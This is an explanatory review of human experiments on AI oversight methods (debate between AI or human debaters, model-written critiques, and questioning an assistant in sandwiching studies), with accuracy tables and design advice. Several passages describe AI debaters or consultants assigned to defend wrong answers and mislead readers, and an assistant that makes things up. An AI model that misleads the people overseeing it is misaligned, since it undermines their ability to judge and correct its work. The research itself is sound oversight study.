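Excerpts keep a document's own words, so they avoid the errors a summarizer can add. But readers who see only excerpts depend on whoever chose them, because a genuine quotation can support a false answer if the passage that contradicts that answer is left out. One way to reduce this risk is to have two people choose the excerpts, each defending a different answer. When the two sides also argue their case, AI researchers call the procedure debate. Michael and colleagues explain that Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018 to have two AI systems argue in front of a human reader. The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one.

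Two experiments at New York University in 2022 found no benefit from giving readers opposing arguments, while two later experiments found that debate helped readers a lot. The two pairs used different comparison groups, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

### Ninety seconds with the story

For the 90-second experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters. The wrong answers were tempting, in that either at least three of QuALITY's five timed readers had chosen them or more than half of the untimed readers had named them the best of the wrong options. Writers earned $0.10 each time a reader chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder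 to defend.

The 194 readers could click on an excerpt to jump to it in the story. Three readers judged each question in each condition. The table shows readers' accuracy by how the wrong answer had qualified.

| Material | Wrong answer met both criteria | Hurried readers' choice only | Untimed readers' choice only | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 69 seconds |
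| Story and excerpts | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 57 seconds |

On the questions in the first column, which are about half of the total, excerpts raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and adding arguments lowered it by 1.6 points. Each percentage in that column is based on roughly 2,200 judgments, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of at least 2.6 points. The excerpts therefore probably helped. The drop from adding arguments could be due to chance, although accuracy was lower with arguments in all three columns.

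The benefit is also modest. Assuming careful readers with unlimited time would get about 90% of these questions right, the excerpts alone restored about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the time limit, and the excerpts with arguments restored about a sixth.

One question was about what showed the humility of Si Pond, a famous space pilot who had just retired. The correct answer is that he didn't expect people at the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar, to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behavior at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the correct answer quoted Si's pleasure at finally sitting in the bar and his flustered reply when a woman recognized his space pin. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that Si didn't care for symbols of prestige. That writer quoted two passages about his modest finances and one in which he would have preferred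 a more tangible reward than the watch.

All of these quotations are genuine, but the three about money and the watch don't describe how Si behaved at the banquet, and wanting a better reward is not humility. A reader can see this gap by comparing the excerpts with the proposed answer, but the argument's interpretation connects the two and makes the gap easier to miss.

Lack of time doesn't seem to explain why the arguments didn't help. Two full-length arguments with a typical number of excerpts come to nearly 400 words, more than most people can read in 90 seconds even if they ignore the story, and some pilot readers complained about this when they had only 60 seconds. But raising the limit to 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference to accuracy, and the small gains were largest for readers who had only the story. In the main experiment, most readers who had arguments finished with half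 a minute to spare.

Features unrelated to the truth also influenced readers. For every ten words added to an argument, readers were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ in length. Each additional excerpt raised the chance of choosing an answer by 2.8 points when readers saw only excerpts, and by 4.2 points when they also saw the arguments. In the second case, a side with three excerpts instead of one could gain about eight points, more than the excerpts added to accuracy overall. Part of this effect may be reasonable, because it is easier to find excerpts for an answer with more support in the story.

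After the experiment, 91 readers described their strategies. Of these, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, some after finding them misleading. Neither group was more accurate than the other, but readers who said they had read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't.

### Adding counter-arguments

When each side argues only once, neither can point out the other's mistakes. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired writers to rebut the existing arguments, with further excerpts if they wished. In one question, the wrong answer was that an alien ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The writer rebutting it pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

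The researchers also chose more capable readers, keeping the 16 of 32 freelancers who did best in a pilot, and gave them more time. Readers judged each question twice, before and after seeing the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes each time. In a comparison condition, readers had the story and the excerpts but no arguments.

Readers answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. Under the first payment scheme, abstaining paid best for readers who were less than 60% sure. Many readers were overconfident, so the researchers raised this threshold to 75%. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

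| Payment favors abstaining | Judgment | Material besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy when not abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% sure | First | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Below 60% sure | First | Excerpts and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Below 60% sure | Second | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Below 60% sure | Second | Excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
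| Below 75% sure | First | Excerpts | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Below 75% sure | First | Excerpts and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Below 75% sure | Second | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Below 75% sure | Second | Excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

With abstentions excluded, neither the arguments, the counter-arguments nor the payment scheme had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The experiment had so few readers that it could have missed a small effect, but it showed no sign of the large improvement that supporters of debate hoped for.

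Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. Parrish and colleagues read four of the stories and graded everything written about them. Both sides averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly addressed the opposing argument.

The table suggests a use for abstention. Among readers with counter-arguments, the stricter scheme reduced wrong answers by 7.4 points and correct answers by 7.5 points, so about half the answers they gave up were correct, as you would expect from guessing. Readers with only excerpts gave up about two correct answers for each wrong one. The comparison is rough, since readers had more practice by the time the scheme changed, but it suggests that arguments can lead readers to answer when they are only guessing.

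### Hiding the story from the reader

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, readers never saw the story and relied on what the debaters chose to reveal. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and readers. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debate team, and six were members of the research team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations so that readers knew they were genuine. Readers could ask questions between rounds and had no time limit. They could end the debate when they wished, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

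The comparison was with consultancy. A lone consultant had twice the space, so readers received up to the same amount of text per round.

Readers chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The ceiling was about 92.5%, because debaters thought some reference answers were wrong or arguable. No group answered without help, but readers began most debates close to a 50–50 guess. Measured from 50%, debate closed 80% of the gap to the ceiling and consultancy closed 56%.

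The advantage of debate is barely statistically significant, both before and after adjusting for differences between readers. The researchers introduced consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, so the two groups of sessions were not fully comparable.

Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, but debaters wrote more per round. Multiplying average rounds by average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy, a difference of a tenth. Reading 3,600 characters at normal speed takes less than three minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for the story. Judges also spend time asking questions and waiting for replies, and two debaters have to read the story first.

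*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with the AI model GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and software selected the one judged most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. Debaters had up to 150 words per argument and consultants had 300, so either kind of transcript had at most 900 words. Software showed quotations in green if they matched the story exactly and in yellow if they didn't.

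The main test had 21 readers, 47 questions and 953 judgments. Readers were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a later test with 24 other questions, readers from the same pool saw only the question and the two answers, and were right 60% of the time.

Readers were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or read a finished transcript. This suggests that the benefit of debate did not come from the chance to ask questions. Using transcripts also takes less work, because one transcript can serve any number of readers.

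Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments and report more than a thousand hours of readers' time. If the hours cover all the judgments, each took more than nine minutes on average. A 900-word transcript takes about four minutes to read, but readers also had to explain each decision in writing, and some had to wait for replies. Nine minutes is still less than half the time needed to read the story, but the saving is smaller than one would expect from the word count.

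### What went wrong in debates and consultancies

Both research teams reread the sessions in which readers chose the wrong answer and recorded one or more causes for each error.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues: consultancy / debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|
| Reader couldn't get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | 52% / not applicable | 74% / not applicable |
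| Side defending the correct answer used the evidence poorly | 20% / 46% | 13% / 67% |
| Reader missed or misread something important | 20% / 38% | 11% / 25% |
| Side defending the correct answer didn't respond adequately to its opponent | 0% / 21% | not applicable / 26% |
| Reader followed a mistaken intuition | 24% / 29% | 3% / 5% |

Each percentage from Michael and colleagues is based on about 25 sessions, so only the large differences are informative. The main causes of failure were still the same in both experiments. Consultancy failed mostly because readers could not learn what a dishonest consultant had left out. If a consultant replied that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, readers could not tell whether that was true.

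Readers were more accurate with debate than with a single human consultant, even though the consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and the two debaters together revealed only 3.5%. Michael and colleagues suggest that readers can give some credit to a claim that a debater hasn't backed with a quotation if the opponent, who has also read the story, fails to refute it.

Debate failed most often when the side with the correct answer overlooked the best passage. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the story often contained a quotation that would have settled the question, but the model didn't use it or repeated one it had already used. Weak excerpts may also explain why Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters (78% accuracy in debate and 80% in consultancy). GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters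 did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated.

A quarter of the human debates that readers judged incorrectly ended after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the reader switched to the wrong answer and immediately ended the debate.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once. In the last column, a positive number means that readers were more accurate with debate.

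| Experiment | Access to the story | Time | Rounds | Comparison | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, arguments only | Yes | 90 seconds | 1 | Story and the same excerpts | −1.6 points |
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | Yes | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | 2 | Story and excerpts | −3 or 0 points, depending on payment |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No | No limit | 2.7 on average | One consultant | +10 points |
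| Khan and colleagues | No | More than 9 minutes on average | 3 | One consultant; no help | +10 points; +28 points |

The results conflict mostly because the comparison groups differed. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, readers without arguments still had excerpts chosen by writers on opposite sides. They already had much of what a debate provides, so the experiments measured only what the arguments added. In the other two experiments, the comparison groups had evidence chosen by only one side or no evidence. The four results are consistent if most of the benefit of a debate comes from seeing excerpts from both sides and the arguments add little.

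Khan and colleagues tested this more directly, but with GPT-4-Turbo as the reader. The model was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Debaters defending the wrong answer had more room to mislead when they could use their own words. Human readers may react differently, although 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

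Parrish and colleagues found no benefit, but a lack of genuine quotations can't explain this, since their writers took excerpts directly from the story. Verified quotation may still be necessary for debate to work when the story is hidden. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct.

The number of rounds is a weaker explanation for debate's advantage over consultancy. Human readers made mistakes by stopping too early, but when Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds with AI readers, accuracy was highest after one or two. Longer transcripts don't explain the advantage either, because it remained after they made the word limits equal. They also tested arguments of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words with human readers. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 models, including this one, accuracy in debates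 without reader questions stayed between 86% and 92%.

Access to the text also matters, because readers need an opponent to tell them that the phrase "bounty hunter" never appears in the story only if they can't search it themselves. The absolute scores in the table can't be compared across experiments, because the later experiments used only questions on which careful readers had agreed. The scores therefore don't show whether reading a debate for nine minutes is better than spending nine minutes with the story and a few good excerpts.

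Consultancy may also be a weak comparison, because the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant chooses its own answer. *Confirmation bias* notes that its authors knew of no public test in which human readers did better with an oversight procedure than with a modern AI model that was free to choose. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI model with the full story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so readers would have been more accurate if they had accepted its answers than if they had read a debate. Debate is more useful when there is reason to think the model might be wrong or dishonest, and making the consultant defend a wrong answer imitates those cases.

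### Debates about facts outside a story

Unlike readers of an obscure science fiction story, people who judge a report on public health often have an opinion about the answer beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with readers who held either mainstream or skeptical views. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, readers in both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

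Consultancy also made some readers more confident in their mistakes. Among readers with mainstream views who were wrong both beforehand and afterward, confidence rose 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. An organization that sends only low-confidence judgments to a second reader would miss many of these errors.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used no source text. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate or consultancy, and chose again. The debaters wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds and supplied no verified quotations.

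Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% in the consultancy group. The contrast is partly due to the debate group starting ten points lower and having more room to improve. The nine-point difference between the final scores is within the margin of error of about 15 points.

Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, although neither gain was significant on its own. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Debate probably helped, but readers were still wrong about four times in ten. Their accuracy was much lower than the 88% in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, perhaps partly because they lacked evidence they could check, though the subject matter and participants also differed.

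In the experiment, discussing a debate with other people barely changed accuracy (63% before and 62% after). When the researchers instead combined individual answers by a vote weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65% of the time, compared with 46% before the debates. In Khan and colleagues' study, voting among up to six readers per question also raised accuracy, from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Those readers saw different transcripts of debates on the same question, so a vote could correct both a reader's mistake and a debater's poor choice of quotation.

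### Choosing the excerpts

When a reader can't open the document, people or models on both sides of the question should choose the excerpts. A single selector can hide the decisive passage, and asking that selector for more is a poor substitute for an opponent with a reason to reveal it. Software should also check that each quotation is exact, which takes almost no time. It can't detect a quotation taken out of context, so the other side should be able to add the surrounding sentences.

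Both sides should have the same number of excerpts and the same word limit, because extra material easily attracts readers. Within those limits, finding the right passage is a better use of effort than improving the argument. An AI debater could list every passage that bears on the question before choosing which to quote. A designer can test how well this works on questions whose decisive passage is known, by counting how often readers are shown that passage.

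If readers can open the document even briefly, excerpts from both sides with links to the text are the best starting point. Arguments are worth adding only if a trial shows that they make readers more accurate than the excerpts alone. If the procedure includes arguments, readers should wait for a reply before deciding, and for a further reply if they change their minds.

Readers' confidence can help decide which judgments need a second look, but the right threshold varies. Khan and colleagues found that readers were 94% accurate on the 65% of debates in which they were at least 75% confident. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, readers were only 88% accurate when they were at least 95% confident. A designer therefore has to set the threshold by giving test questions to the organization's own readers.

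Preparing excerpts and arguments by hand takes a lot of time. Parrish and colleagues' first group of writers took about an hour to read a story and defend one answer to each of about 14 questions, so preparing both sides of a question took more than eight minutes. Excerpts saved the median reader 15 seconds. At that rate, about 34 people would have to use the same excerpts before readers saved more time than the writers spent, although choosing excerpts without writing arguments would take less time. An AI model therefore has to select the excerpts unless many people will read the same material or accuracy matters enough to justify the time.

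Some questions remain difficult even with good excerpts. Parrish and colleagues noticed that when a question concerned a story's mood or another matter of interpretation, the two sides were often about equally convincing and both answers could be defended. Whether a report or proposal is good is often this kind of question. A designer who uses debate for such questions should first check how often careful readers of the full document agree, and should let readers answer that neither side has made its case.

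## Giving readers critiques written by a model

In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A simpler procedure has no opposing sides and gives the reader a list of possible flaws in the work. The reader then has to confirm or dismiss each flaw instead of finding it. Saunders and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2022, with critiques written by a language model.

### How the experiment worked

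Each reader got a passage, a question about it, and a summary, at most a paragraph long, that answered the question. Readers had to list as many different flaws in the summary as they could and rate the summary from 1 to 7. Some readers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could click a button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it.

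The model wrote some of the summaries. A person wrote the rest, some honestly and some with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. *ai written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary by a former colleague of the team, reprints an example in which the question is what happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990. In the misleading summary, Israeli soldiers came to take her mother. The model's critique correctly points out that they took her father.

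Readers could see the whole passage and had no time limit. The passages ran from about 1,500 to 2,900 words, which takes 7 to 13 minutes to read at normal speed, but the instructions were to read only as much as necessary. In an early version of the experiment, readers spent just over six minutes per summary, so many of them probably skimmed. The experiment therefore tested whether critiques help people notice flaws in something they could have checked in full. With a book or a long report, readers would have to take some critiques on trust, and a false critique could do more damage.

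### What readers found

Readers given critiques found about 50% more flaws, with increases for all three kinds of summary. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the same 50% figure for model-written summaries alone. For honest human summaries, the researchers show the increase in a chart without stating its size.

| Kind of summary | Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
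|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Summaries in which readers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Written by the model | Average rating (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberately misleading | Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Deliberately misleading | Valid flaws found per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Deliberately misleading | Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted flaws provide the best evidence, because the person who wrote the misleading summary could say whether a reader had found the flaw in it. The gain of 18 points is statistically significant but imprecise, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points. Even with critiques, readers missed the planted flaw more often than they found it.

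Readers graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical. With critiques, they found more flaws at every grade, but the largest increase was in minor ones. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions, and readers' reports of omissions rose more than their reports of inaccuracies. Pointing out omissions is of limited use because every summary leaves something out. For example, the model criticized a summary of the context of a 1997 tournament for not naming the winners, but whether that is a flaw depends on what the reader wanted to know.

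The critiques did not save time. In the early version, readers found 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. In the main experiment, readers with critiques took slightly longer because they had more flaws to write down.

### Wrong and trivial critiques

The model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so some bad critiques were inevitable. Random samples from a separate test of critique quality include examples. One summary, about US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, had "principals" where it should have had "principles". All five of the model's critiques were about this word, and two of them proposed adding an "l" or an "a". For a summary about the coronavirus in Los Angeles, one of the eight critiques identified a real error: the article did not say that the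 city was using a Navy ship to move people away from infection hotspots. Three of the others were just complaints about unnecessary information, in slightly different words.

Readers filtered out some of the bad critiques, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged that 71% of the flaws reported by readers with critiques were valid, almost the same share as for readers without critiques. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that readers were not simply accepting bad critiques.

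Readers with critiques made more invalid objections even though the invalid share stayed stable, because they reported more flaws in total. The table implies about 0.23 invalid objections per summary for a reader without critiques and about 0.39 for a reader with them. If someone else has to deal with each objection, the extra invalid ones add to that person's work.

### Whether judgments improved

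A longer list of flaws doesn't always lead to a better judgment, because the reader may accept a false objection, mark down sound work for trivial faults, or work through the model's list and miss a worse flaw that isn't on it.

The experiment gives some evidence that readers adopted the model's list. They copied about as many critiques as unaided readers found flaws. Since they reported only 50% more flaws in total than unaided readers, they must have written about half as many of their own. The experiment can't show whether they stopped looking or whether the list already contained what they would have written. Readers of the misleading summaries who were given critiques still reported valid flaws other than the planted one. They reported 0.24 per summary, compared with 0.18 for readers without critiques, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

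The experiment did not measure how often critiques led readers to underrate sound summaries. Ratings of the model-written summaries fell by 0.7 points, which could mean that readers had been too generous before or that they became too harsh. Nobody established which of the model-written summaries were sound, and the misleading summaries were all deliberately flawed.

In the StorySumm experiment, freelancers who saw GPT-4's suggestions rejected 50 of the 60 flawed summaries but also 15 of the 36 sound ones. At those rates, readers judging 1,000 summaries, 100 of them flawed, would reject 83 flawed summaries and 375 sound ones. Someone would then have to review 458 rejections, about four fifths of them mistaken.

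Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure accuracy directly. Readers compared summaries with or without critiques, and the verdict of five unaided readers served as the reference answer. Critiques written by people made a single reader significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model had a small effect that could have been due to chance, though readers did compare faster. The researchers gave up this design because a clear answer would have taken far more work. Another weakness was that five unaided readers may all miss the same flaw, so a reader who found it with a critique would count as wrong.

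### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

A reader who sees only critiques depends on the model to state every important flaw. To test whether it does, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two summaries for the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, a person judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

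Selecting summaries by the probability estimates gave better summaries than selecting them with the critiques. Showing the person eight critiques per summary narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and there was no sign that larger models would. In a related test on pairs of honest and misleading summaries, using the model's estimate identified the honest one more often than using its critiques, however many it generated.

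The model may be detecting flaws that it fails to explain. The estimate may also partly reflect clues such as writing style, which can predict quality without pointing to a flaw. The estimates again did better on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

A short or trivial list of critiques is weak evidence that a text is sound. A designer could also show readers the model's estimate of the probability that a passage has a flaw. If the estimate is high but the critiques are only a few complaints about spelling, readers would have a reason to read the passage. The risk is that they will defer to the estimate.

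### Whether readers stop looking

OpenAI's next study looked at critiques of computer code instead of summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that paid reviewers helped by a model wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist than the model did by itself.

A smaller experiment on code gives the clearest evidence about how readers use a ready-made list of problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in short programs and had 29 developers review the code. The developers worked from scratch, from a GPT-4 review, or from a review that listed every planted problem and that they believed an AI system had written.

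| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the developer's final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported, including others (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so developers who started from them added very little. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and concentrated on the lines of code it had mentioned. Most of the additional problems they reported were of low severity. The developers were no more confident than those working from scratch, and no faster. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

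With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment can't rule out a considerable benefit or harm from GPT-4's reviews. The true share of planted problems that developers find with these reviews could plausibly be from a third to two thirds. The evidence that the reviews changed where developers looked is stronger. Such a change would matter more in a long report, which has many more parts a reader could neglect.

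The form of the help also affects how much readers defer to it. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of an AI assistant with people checking single sentences for factual errors. They concentrated on sentences the assistant was unsure about, where it was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people were right 71.3% of the time. If the assistant showed its verdict, reasoning or confidence, people too often followed it when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped people when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Once people had more practice, this benefit disappeared, and the versions with verdicts made them less accurate.

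A critique gives a verdict with reasons, so it resembles the versions that misled people. But the sentences were short and the evidence came from the web, whereas someone judging a 50-page report can't settle most objections with one search result.

### Long answers and scientific papers

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test model critiques with people judging long texts. None appears to report missed flaws, false alarms and time together.

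The second study in *Confirmation bias* tested something close to critiques written by a model. Participants did online research to decide whether long answers by GPT-4 were right, and one group also got structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance contained suggestions about what to investigate but no claims that anything was wrong, so a list of specific flaws might have worked better.

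Most other recent work concerns peer review, where unaided readers could do much better. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. Their own trial doesn't show whether critiques would help, because reviewers could not use AI to evaluate papers.

Studies of people reviewing papers with AI help have mostly measured how good the reviews seem. *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, by Livaudais and Iourovitski, reports average scores, out of 5, of 3.3 for reviews by people alone and 3.5 to 4.2 for reviews by people using one of three AI tools. The authors work for the company that makes the highest-scoring tool. Raters' expectations changed the scores by a similar amount. They gave 3.0 on average when told that AI might be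 involved and 3.7 when not told. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which participants in another conference preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Neither result shows that anyone judged a paper more correctly.

The evidence about the critiques themselves is better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the issues that AI reviewers raised were ones that no human reviewer had raised.

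Rating the criticisms took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes each. At that rate, an expert would need about an hour and a quarter to check a list of eight. Checking can therefore take up much of the time that a reader hoped to save by using critiques, but a reader who skips it loses its protection against false alarms.

AI critics also miss flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were details Litvak had deleted. The model in the 2022 experiment mostly complained about omissions, but it could compare each summary with its source, while Litvak's systems had no fuller version of the papers to check. Litvak did not count false alarms, so although combining the systems' lists catches more errors,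 it may also bury them among mistaken criticisms.

The NeurIPS 2026 conference may provide a direct test. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), the organizers randomly assigned reviewers to no AI help, open-ended help from a language model, or structured help.

### When to show the critiques, and to whom

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers an AI review only after they have submitted their own comments. The same order makes sense for readers of long texts, since they would choose where to look before seeing the model's critique. This takes more time than starting from the critique, but starting from the AI review did not save developers any time.

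Another option is to give the critiques to only one of two readers. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, argues on theoretical grounds that two reviewers who see the same AI assessment may repeat its errors and miss the problems it misses, so an editor learns less from the second review. Showing the assessment after reviewers have formed their own judgments only partly solves this, because reviewers who know in advance which issues it will cover may leave those issues to the AI.

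Critiques should also point to the relevant part of the source. Saunders and colleagues found that highlighted quotations saved readers almost a minute per summary but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting any words shared by the critique and the passage saved nearly as much time, so a designer can get most of this benefit without asking the model for quotations. The saving could be larger in a long document, where finding the right page takes longer.

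Before relying on critiques, an organization should test them on both sound texts and texts with planted flaws, giving critiques to some readers and not to others. The planted flaws should include deletions, which AI critics are likely to miss. The sound texts are just as important, because without them the organization can't measure how much good work the critiques would lead readers to reject.

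## Letting readers question an AI assistant

Readers can choose what to ask an AI assistant and follow up on its replies, whereas a list of critiques is fixed before they see it. In the five-minute story experiment by Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, readers with the assistant were more accurate than either the readers or the assistant alone. In experiments on other tasks, the combination has usually not outperformed both the person and the assistant alone.

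### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, the model is better at the task than the participants but worse than the experts. The participants work with the model, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts judge how well the participants did. The researchers then revise the procedure and try again, hoping to find one that people could trust when no expert is available to check the result.

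Cotra illustrated the method with medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with a lot of outdated and mistaken writing. People without medical training would try to get only sound advice from it without consulting a doctor or textbook. Clinicians would then grade the advice.

Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's proposal in two ways. They let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and they used an existing answer key in place of the experts.

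### Five minutes with a story and an assistant

Bowman and colleagues hired five people through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, for the story experiment and analyzed the results of four. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. In both conditions, they had the story on screen and five minutes per question. The researchers asked them not to read the story from start to finish, and warned that they would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if they accepted the assistant's answers.

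| | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 48.6% | 17 |
| Readers alone, four answers combined | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model alone, answering directly | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66.9% | 17 |
| Readers with the model | 76.8% | 7 |
| Readers with the model, four answers combined | 86.0% | 11 |
| Untimed readers, majority of three | 93.5% | not reported |

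The model scored best when the researchers had it write out its reasoning 20 times and base its answer on the version that a reward model rated highest.

Readers gained 28 points from the assistant. They could have gained 11 to 18 of those points by copying the model's answers, depending on how well they prompted it, so the other 10 to 18 points came from something the readers did. If a single reader with no time limit scores 85% to 91%, the assistant restored two thirds to three quarters of the accuracy lost to the time limit.

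To combine the four answers, the researchers multiplied the probabilities the readers gave each option, so an unsure reader had little influence. This barely raised the score of readers without the assistant but raised the score of those with it by nine points, probably because they had asked it different questions and made different mistakes. But four readers at five minutes each use up to 20 minutes in total. One person could read the story in about that time and score roughly as well.

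### What the readers asked for

The readers' most reliable tactic on the stories was to ask a question and then ask for a quotation that contained the answer. They could then search the story for the quoted words to check that the passage was real. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that led them to the right page. The instructions had suggested asking for quotations and searching for them, so the readers didn't come up with the tactic entirely by themselves.

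In one published conversation, a reader questioned an unreliable assistant to find out what Dennis, a space patrol captain, had lost besides money because of a night in a pleasure palace. The reader asked for the passage with the answer, but the assistant quoted one in which Dennis rereads a letter and ignores a dancer, which didn't answer the question. The reader then asked about details in the answer options. When asked whether Dennis was ever mugged, the assistant replied "yes" and described his revenge on a space pirate. But its replies about his girlfriend, whom he had lost, and about rehab, which he never entered, were enough for the reader to choose the correct option.

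Readers found the assistant much less useful for questions of interpretation, such as the message of a story. It tended to make things up or rely on weak hints in the text. Readers also can't settle such questions with a quotation, their main way of checking the assistant's answers. Someone judging whether a report's argument is convincing would have the same problem.

### How much weight the result can bear

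The gain over unaided readers is too large to be an accident of sampling. The ten-point lead over the model's best score is less certain, because the researchers tested the model on all of the roughly 2,000 questions and the readers on a random 100. A sample that small could easily have been several points easier than average, which would account for part of that lead. The 19-point lead of the combined answers is harder to explain this way.

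The excluded fifth participant, a speed reader, got 89% right without the assistant. Including that person would have raised the unaided average from 49% to about 57%. The exclusion fits the design, but it removes the kind of reader who might gain nothing from an assistant. An organization with fast, experienced reviewers should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

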